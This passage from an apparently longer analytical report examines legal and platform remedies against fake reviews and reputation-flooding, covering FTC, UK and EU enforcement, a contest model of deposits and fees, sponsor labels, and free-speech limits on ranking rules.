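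The FTC was slow to start enforcing its consumer review rule. By December 22, 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies, it had brought one case under the rule, against Growth Cave, a seller of online business courses, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). The same day, it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service with a tool that generated reviews, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Companies that post AI-written fake reviews now face more legal risk than companies that sell the software.

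In April 2026 the FTC brought a case against TruHeight, which claimed its supplements would make children taller. The FTC alleged that employees and suppliers had written reviews, and that customers had received free products or discounts for five-star reviews. Frankfurt Kurnit's *It's a Tall Tale* adds that the company had run fake social media profiles that posted software-generated comments on its own pages. The company and its two principals must pay $750,000, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Bars TruHeight Growth Claims, Imposes $750,000 Payment*. That is about the maximum penalty for 14 reviews, and the payment also settles the health claims.

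On May 11, 2026, the Justice Department sued Premium Home Service and its owner on a referral from the FTC, Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule* reports. The department is seeking civil penalties under the rule, which the TruHeight settlement did not test in court. In November, the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay its customers $100 million, partly over suppressed negative reviews, according to Newsroom America. The settlement also covers broken shipping promises and misleading supply chain claims, so it doesn't show what hiding reviews alone costs a company.

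### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 goes further. Since April 2025 it has banned fake reviews and reviews that conceal an incentive, and required websites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep such reviews out. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the country's consumer regulator, can decide cases and fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

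The CMA's main results on reviews in 2025 came from an investigation it began in 2021 under the previous law. In January Google promised to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that had used fake reviews to boost their ratings, and in June Amazon promised to act against sellers and reviewers who cheat. Neither company paid a fine. The first eight cases the CMA opened under its new powers, in November, concerned pricing practices such as hidden fees.

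In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned commissioning or submitting false reviews since May 2022. It also bans traders from claiming that reviews come from real customers unless they take reasonable steps to check. National authorities enforce the directive, and in coordinated cross-border cases the maximum fine must be at least 4 percent of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. In May 2025 the European Commission and national authorities asked SHEIN how it presents rankings, reviews and ratings, as part of a wider inquiry into its sales practices.

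The directive also requires a search service to disclose payments it receives for a higher ranking, and a company to make clear when it has paid for a favourable article about its product. But when a client pays a reputation firm to improve its ranking through the firm's own work, the search service receives no payment to disclose.

### True, signed and lawful

None of these laws limits how much a company may publish about itself. The contractor in the earlier example, whose fifty accurate pages pushed fifty complaints out of sight, has not written fake reviews or hidden a sponsor. The American rule does prohibit suppressing reviews, but that provision covers threatening reviewers, or hiding bad reviews on a company's own site while presenting the rest as complete. The complaints about the contractor are all still online, on sites it doesn't control.

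Consumer law is also designed to protect buyers, which limits its use against reputation management aimed at other readers. The ambassador who wanted an article off the first page was not selling anything, and most of Epstein's intended readers were scientists and acquaintances. General laws against deception still apply in some cases. A software firm that ranks itself first and falsely claims to have tested every rival could be breaking them, but courts generally allow a firm to boast that its product is the best.

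Stricter penalties for fakes should push companies towards true content. That would help readers who would otherwise have believed something false, but not readers who can no longer find complaints about those companies.

### Fees, deposits and proof of purchase

AI has made fake reviews cheaper to produce, but platforms can restore some of the cost. Amazon does this by giving more weight to reviews from verified purchasers, though sellers have adapted by refunding reviewers. The policy also gives less weight to honest reviewers who bought the product elsewhere, and a similar check wouldn't work for opinions about a person, such as an ambassador, because there is no purchase to verify.

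Charging for each post would reduce the number of posts, but it would also drive away volunteers, who earn nothing from posting. A forum could avoid much of this loss by holding a small deposit when a new account posts and keeping it only if moderators remove the post.

The contest model with four firms gives an idea of the effect. Suppose text costs 0.1 a unit and the filter misses 20 percent of planted content. Without a deposit each visible unit costs a firm 0.5, and independent content makes up less than 7 percent of what buyers see. With a deposit of 1, a firm loses 0.8 on average for each unit it tries to publish. Since it needs five attempts for each visible unit, the cost rises to

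(0.1 + 0.8) / 0.2 = 4.5

Independent content then makes up 60 percent. If moderators wrongly remove 2 percent of an honest member's posts, that member loses an average of 0.02 per post. The deposit makes failure expensive, as Hu recommends. This strengthens the filter without making it more accurate.

Deposits would work only on sites with a gatekeeper. Firms could move their content to their own websites or to forums that charge nothing. Poor members and people without a bank card might also leave, and moderators would face angrier appeals once money was involved.

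### Labels for machines and for sponsors

Labels are meant to reduce what a firm gains from content by helping readers discount it. Provenance labels record how someone made a text. The EU's AI Act, for example, includes requirements to mark machine-generated text and to disclose AI authorship of some texts on matters of public interest. Such a label would be of little use against reputation management because, like an AI detector, it doesn't show who paid for a page.

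A label that named whoever paid would be more useful. Google already allows companies to buy links if they tag the links as sponsored, so that the links don't raise anyone's ranking. A similar tag for whole pages, naming the sponsor, would let a search engine treat everything one company paid for as coming from one source. Google could then apply its usual limit of two listings per site to each sponsor, so fifty accurate pages from one company would take two places in the results instead of ten.

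A sponsor limit would rely on companies to label themselves. Those willing to do so are mostly not the ones causing the problem, and a firm that left the label off would gain places from one that included it. The limit would therefore need a penalty for hiding the sponsor and investigators who could trace payments. It would also have to apply to AI answers, because a reader who sees only a summary never sees the label.

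### Paying for independent content

A platform or a government could pay for more independent content instead of reducing the flood. In the contest model, each extra unit of independent content replaces one that firms would have published, as long as firms are flooding at all.

A fee could provide the money, if the platform could tell firms from volunteers and charge only the firms. With text at 0.1 a unit and no filter, a fee of 2.9 a unit would cut visible content from 750 units to 25, of which 40 percent would be independent. If the platform spent the income on independent reviews at 3 a unit, it could afford only about seven extra reviews, because firms would publish less as reviews increased and so pay less in fees. Independent content would then reach about 70 percent of the total, and each firm would net about 19, compared with 6.5 without the fee.

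Real reviewers are harder to arrange. Consumer Reports in the United States and Which? in Britain pay for product tests mainly with subscribers' money, so much of that work is available only to subscribers. Reviewers employed by a platform might be lenient with its largest advertisers. Companies would also try to influence the reviewers, as they do with journalists. Paid testers are also unlikely to review a roofing firm with three complaints.

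### Agreements to stop

Competing firms that all lose from an arms race could agree to end it. In Hu's repeated game, such a truce can last if each firm can see what the others do, so the firms would probably need an outside auditor with access to their marketing accounts. The auditor would cost less than the campaigns.

Competition law makes such agreements risky. 1-800 Contacts, a large American seller of contact lenses, settled trademark disputes with rivals by agreeing that neither side would advertise on searches for the other's name. The FTC ruled in 2018 that these agreements harmed competition because shoppers saw fewer offers from cheaper sellers. A federal appeals court overturned the decision in 2021, but the case took years and concerned only advertisements, so a company's lawyers would hesitate before approving a broader agreement.

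The FTC's concern was reasonable. In the contest model, a newcomer with no reviews can be seen only by publishing, so an agreement among established firms to publish less could shut it out. An agreement to stop hiding sponsorship would be safer. Neither would help when a single client is burying criticism, because that harms readers, who are not party to any agreement.

### How the remedies compare

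| Remedy | What it changes | Who bears the cost | How firms adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters and updates | Chance of staying visible | Platforms, moderators and honest sites demoted by mistake | Publish more, disguise it better, use new sites |
| Fake-review laws | Penalty | Taxpayers, and honest firms that must prove compliance | Switch to true content or operate from abroad |
| Proof of purchase | Cost | Reviewers who bought elsewhere | Refund the reviewer |
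| Deposits | Penalty for each removed post | New members, slightly | Move to sites without deposits |
| Sponsor labels with a limit on places | Gain | Firms that label honestly | Hide the sponsor |
| Credit for checkable facts | Gain | Search engines | Publish accurate pages that omit complaints |
| Paid independent reviews | Gain | Platforms, subscribers or the public | Court the reviewers |
| Agreements among rivals | Gain from moving first | Newcomers | Cheat where rivals can't see |

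Of the measures in the table, only sponsor limits, deposits and paid reviews would do much about true content, and deposits would do so only where moderators were willing to remove accurate posts for being too numerous. The others mainly reduce falsehood or make it more expensive to flood a particular site.

### Speech, small firms and the power to rank

A law against publishing too many true statements would be hard to defend. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1980 *Central Hudson* decision lets the government restrict truthful commercial speech only if it has a substantial interest and restricts no more than it needs to. Profiles of people have stronger protection because they don't sell anything. A legal limit on volume would also restrict sympathetic speakers, such as the libelled contractor, as much as Eliminalia's clients.

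Defenders of the remedies can reply that ranking rules don't silence anyone, because a page that falls from fourth place to fourteenth is still online. Flooding firms say the same about the complaints they bury. The argument supports rules made by platforms better than rules made by governments. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that platforms' choices about what to show can themselves be protected speech, so an American government that told Google how to rank pages would face a challenge too.

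Many of these rules would be harder for small firms to follow than for large ones. A plumber can't hire a specialist to interpret a policy that has no threshold, and one mistaken demotion could end his business. Ray says Google's updates in 2023 and 2024 hurt small publishers whose writing was original, and that many of the affected sites have never recovered. A remedy that applies only above a generous volume would spare most small firms, since one with ten pages about its services would never reach a limit meant for firms with a thousand. However, publishing the threshold would tell flooders how much they could post without triggering the remedy.

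The most serious objection is that Google decides both what counts as manipulation and which businesses people find, while selling advertisements to businesses unhappy with the results. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google's restrictions on third-party content unfairly demoted news publishers that earn money from it.

Google now applies these restrictions more gently in the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries). Its reviewers no longer penalise the pages there, but Google may treat the part of a site that contains them as separate from the rest, so that it ranks on its own merits over time. Publishers in the area can appeal, and Google promises them a quick and detailed answer. In some cases they can also take the dispute to mediation. Elsewhere, Google's reviewers may still demote the same page.

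The European approach reduces the advantage of a respected host without letting Google punish the publisher, and it gives honest firms a way to correct mistakes. It also lets reputation firms contest decisions, and they can spend more time on disputes than a forum's moderators can. Because both systems apply to the same web pages, researchers could compare search results for the same company names in Paris and New York to measure what the gentler European rule lets through.
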